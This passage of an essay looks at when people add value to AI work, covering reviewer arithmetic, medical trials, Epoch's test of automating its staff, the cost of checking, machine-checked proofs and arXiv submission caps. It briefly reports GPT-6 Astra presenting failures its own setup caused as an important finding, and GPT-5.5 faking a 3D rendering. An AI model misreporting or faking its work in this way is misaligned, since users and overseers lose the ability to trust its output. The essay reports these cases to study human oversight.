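| AI alone | Points gained from fixes | Points lost from overruling | AI with reviewer |
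|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 86% |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 5 | 94.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, yet goes from adding six points to subtracting more than four. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who still fixed half its mistakes would help only if they overruled fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers. Something similar probably happened in chess.

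Someone who relies on AI so much that they accept every answer does exactly as well as the AI alone, so they add nothing. This does harm when the person would have done better alone, or when other people think that someone has checked the answers.

People may be able to learn when to trust AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the earlier analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Results were somewhat better in those conditions, most clearly when the AI also explained its answers. In that case, teams beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by about 0.3, though the true figure could be zero or slightly below.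 Teams that got explanations without feedback fell short of that benchmark by about 0.3.

That is a reason for some optimism, but none of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so something else about them could explain the difference. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues also found that people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. Following a better AI brings the pair up to the AI's level, but going beyond that level requires the person to know something the AI doesn't. Feedback is also slowest where people most need it, such as in choosing research projects.

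### Doctors and patients

Two experiments from 2025 made the same comparison with language models in medicine. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage a set of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors who used only their usual sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. Comparing only the two groups of doctors would have shown that GPT-4 helped them, but not that the doctors added nothing measurable to the model's score.

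In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Those using the models often left out details the model needed, or didn't pick out the right suggestion from its reply.

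Both experiments slightly overstate what the AI can do alone, because a doctor had already noticed which symptoms mattered and written up each case in full. A fairer comparison would have the AI interview the patient itself. The models are also old, and today's may be better at asking about what a patient has left out. That would help patients, but it would also remove one of the things a doctor adds.

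### Epoch tries to automate itself

In those experiments people judged short, self-contained cases. Most jobs involve longer pieces of work, which people still often do better than AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task with no human help.

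*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have sent back every piece of work if an employee had handed it in. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean doing 65% of the work.

The models' worst mistakes were in judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and capped their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person who had set up the experiment properly would have spotted the problem, but someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced one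 with far too much in it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that again none of the six met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models lacked several abilities that Epoch expects of its staff:

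- They reused existing ideas instead of coming up with new ones.
- They settled for their first attempt.
- They had trouble telling which findings mattered most.
- They preferred their own work to better work by people.

The last of these matters most for whether people still have a role, because an AI that can't recognise better work can't yet replace the person who decides whether work is good enough.

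If the old pattern holds, Epoch's staff should gain from working with these models, because the staff are still better alone. This is an inference, since Epoch tested the models against a standard and didn't measure its staff working with AI. The staff may not stay ahead for long. Anthropic's leading model went from 65% to 82% of the standard in about a month, if Epoch graded both rounds alike. Epoch had also dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. People lose their role in this way one task at a time, and the change can be sudden, because an employee still has to check everything when a model reaches 95% of the standard and can stop only when it reaches 100%.

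Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, reached a similar view. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But these gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder to catch.

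### The cost of checking

How much people can gain from imperfect AI depends on how quickly they can tell its good work from its bad. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model older than those in Epoch's tests, did so on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI when the index came out.

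Suppose a project takes five hours by hand and one hour to check, and that someone has to redo failed projects from scratch. A hundred projects done by hand take 500 hours. If AI gets 16% of them right, a person spends 100 hours checking and 420 hours redoing the rest, which is slower than not using AI at all. The general rule is simple:

AI saves time if its success rate > time to check ÷ time to do the work by hand

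With these numbers, AI saves time only if it succeeds on more than 20% of projects. At a 50% success rate, the hundred projects take 350 hours. In practice, a person can often repair a failed project, which lowers the success rate needed.

Some AI work takes much longer to check than it seems it should. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, and catching this required opening the model and inspecting its geometry. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted it. Long projects can be even harder to check. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes tasks built from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met every requirement only 3% of the time. To check that a report had missed nothing, a person might have to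 read much of the same material.

When AI is very good, people who work with it spend nearly all their time checking its output. If it gets 99 projects in 100 right, a careful person still needs 105 hours for all of them, including 100 hours of checking. Someone who skips the checks spends no time and gets one bad project. That choice is easier to make for a restaurant menu than for a bridge. The company that doubled its programmers' output had already started to let changes through without human review. People may therefore keep checking AI longest where mistakes would do the most harm, even if they rarely find any.

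AI can do some of the checking, but only if it can detect the first AI's mistakes. The Decoder notes that an AI judge has the same limits as the AI workers it evaluates. Mathematics is the main exception, because computers can check proofs.

### Proofs that people haven't read

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a flat surface. He thought the answer was only slightly more than the number of points, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model showed that it can be considerably more. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who would have recommended the paper on this result to one of the field's leading journals "without any hesitation". A few weeks before the model's result, an amateur had solved another of Erdős's problems with a subscription to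 GPT-5.4 Pro. This resembles the amateurs' win at chess in 2005, when a good tool could briefly make up for a lack of expertise.

Ten more OpenAI proofs followed in August, and larger results came in the autumn, including a proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind the forces inside atoms and carries a million-dollar prize. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the proof. The written version, still unreleased on 12 November, is 1,147 pages long and would take nearly four months to read at ten pages a day.

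Nobody has to read a proof written in a language such as Lean to rely on the result. Every definition and step has a precise form, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules and from earlier steps, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. Other mathematicians can then use the theorem in their own proofs.

People still have to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be trivial, since any even number is one plus an odd number. Lean would accept that proof, even though it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. An expert can check the definitions for a conjecture about whole numbers in minutes. The definitions for Yang–Mills have to capture a whole physical theory,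 so it made sense to have physicists look at them.

A machine-checked proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. In *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, Linford (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so the new version mostly added certainty. With Yang–Mills, any wider understanding has to come after the certainty.

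In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls that his best theorem came to him just before a conference talk, with a proof that felt obvious. He never wrote it down, so he understood something that nobody else could rely on. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

Understanding has practical uses. A mathematician who knows why a theorem holds can guess whether a slightly different one does, and may see that the same idea works in another field. An AI that can prove the different theorem on request makes the guess less valuable, but somebody still has to think of asking. As Patel argued, AI laboratories may not mind much if a recipe works without anyone knowing why, but people who want to oversee AI research have more reason to mind.

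Explaining a result may also bring less reward once AI has proved it. An article in The Spectator Australia points out that prestige goes to whoever is first, and that grants and students then move on to the next problem. Collas (2026) worries about whether anyone will keep funding shared understanding, which universities have never known how to price. AI will probably write explanations as well as proofs, but each reader will still have to work through them at the speed people learn mathematics.

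### Choosing the questions

Toby Ord thinks mathematicians can move to higher-level work than proof, much as they moved on when computers took over calculation. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. Someone would still have to choose the questions, because more possible statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. If the machine went through them all in turn, every star would burn out before it reached Erdős's question about points.

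He tries to measure how much of the work lies in asking the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the finished theorem except one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question contains 199 of them. This shows that nobody would find a good question by chance, but not that the question was the harder part. "Is this 1,000-digit number prime?" contains thousands of bits and takes no insight to ask.

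Ord's other example is the creation of new fields of mathematics. The ideas behind curved space and fractals needed no advanced mathematics, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. That is a good argument that proving things isn't enough, but it also shows how rarely people come up with such ideas. If the role left to mathematicians is one that only a handful can fill each century, most of them won't keep pace with AI.

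Ord doesn't rule out that AI can already ask good questions. There are no good tests of this skill, so there is no good way to train AI on it. One test would be to give mathematicians an unlabeled mix of questions from people and AI and see which they chose to work on. He also notes that people disagree about whether mathematics will have a long "centaur" period, in which the best proofs need both people and AI. In chess the equivalent period lasted about ten years, and AI has been improving much faster since.

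In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao suggests assuming that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and then asking what should count as success. AI alone may soon be enough to produce true theorems, but if the goal is for people to understand more, AI alone can't achieve it, and progress depends on how fast people can learn.

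### Two papers a month

Researchers in many fields are already producing more than others can look at. Most mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post new papers on arXiv, a free website where volunteers screen submissions before they appear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number that arrived each September:

| September | Submissions |
|---|---|
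| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took two. The latest month's papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. If volunteers spent only ten minutes on each paper, they would need about 6,700 hours a month, roughly what 40 full-time employees work.

On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once. Boboris explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. The new rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its screening and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

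Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how fast volunteers work rather than on how much science people are doing. A scientist with AI and an automated laboratory might go from a question to a result in days. The objection is fair, because the limit treats a careful author of three papers like someone who generates thirty. But without the limit, the careful author's papers would wait in the same queue as everyone else's. Machine-checked proofs could shorten the queue in mathematics, since volunteers wouldn't need to check those results for correctness. Volunteers would still have to judge whether a result was worth anyone's time, and most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean.

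The limit may have little effect because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) points out. Even a stricter limit would only slow the writing, not increase the number of people able to read the papers.
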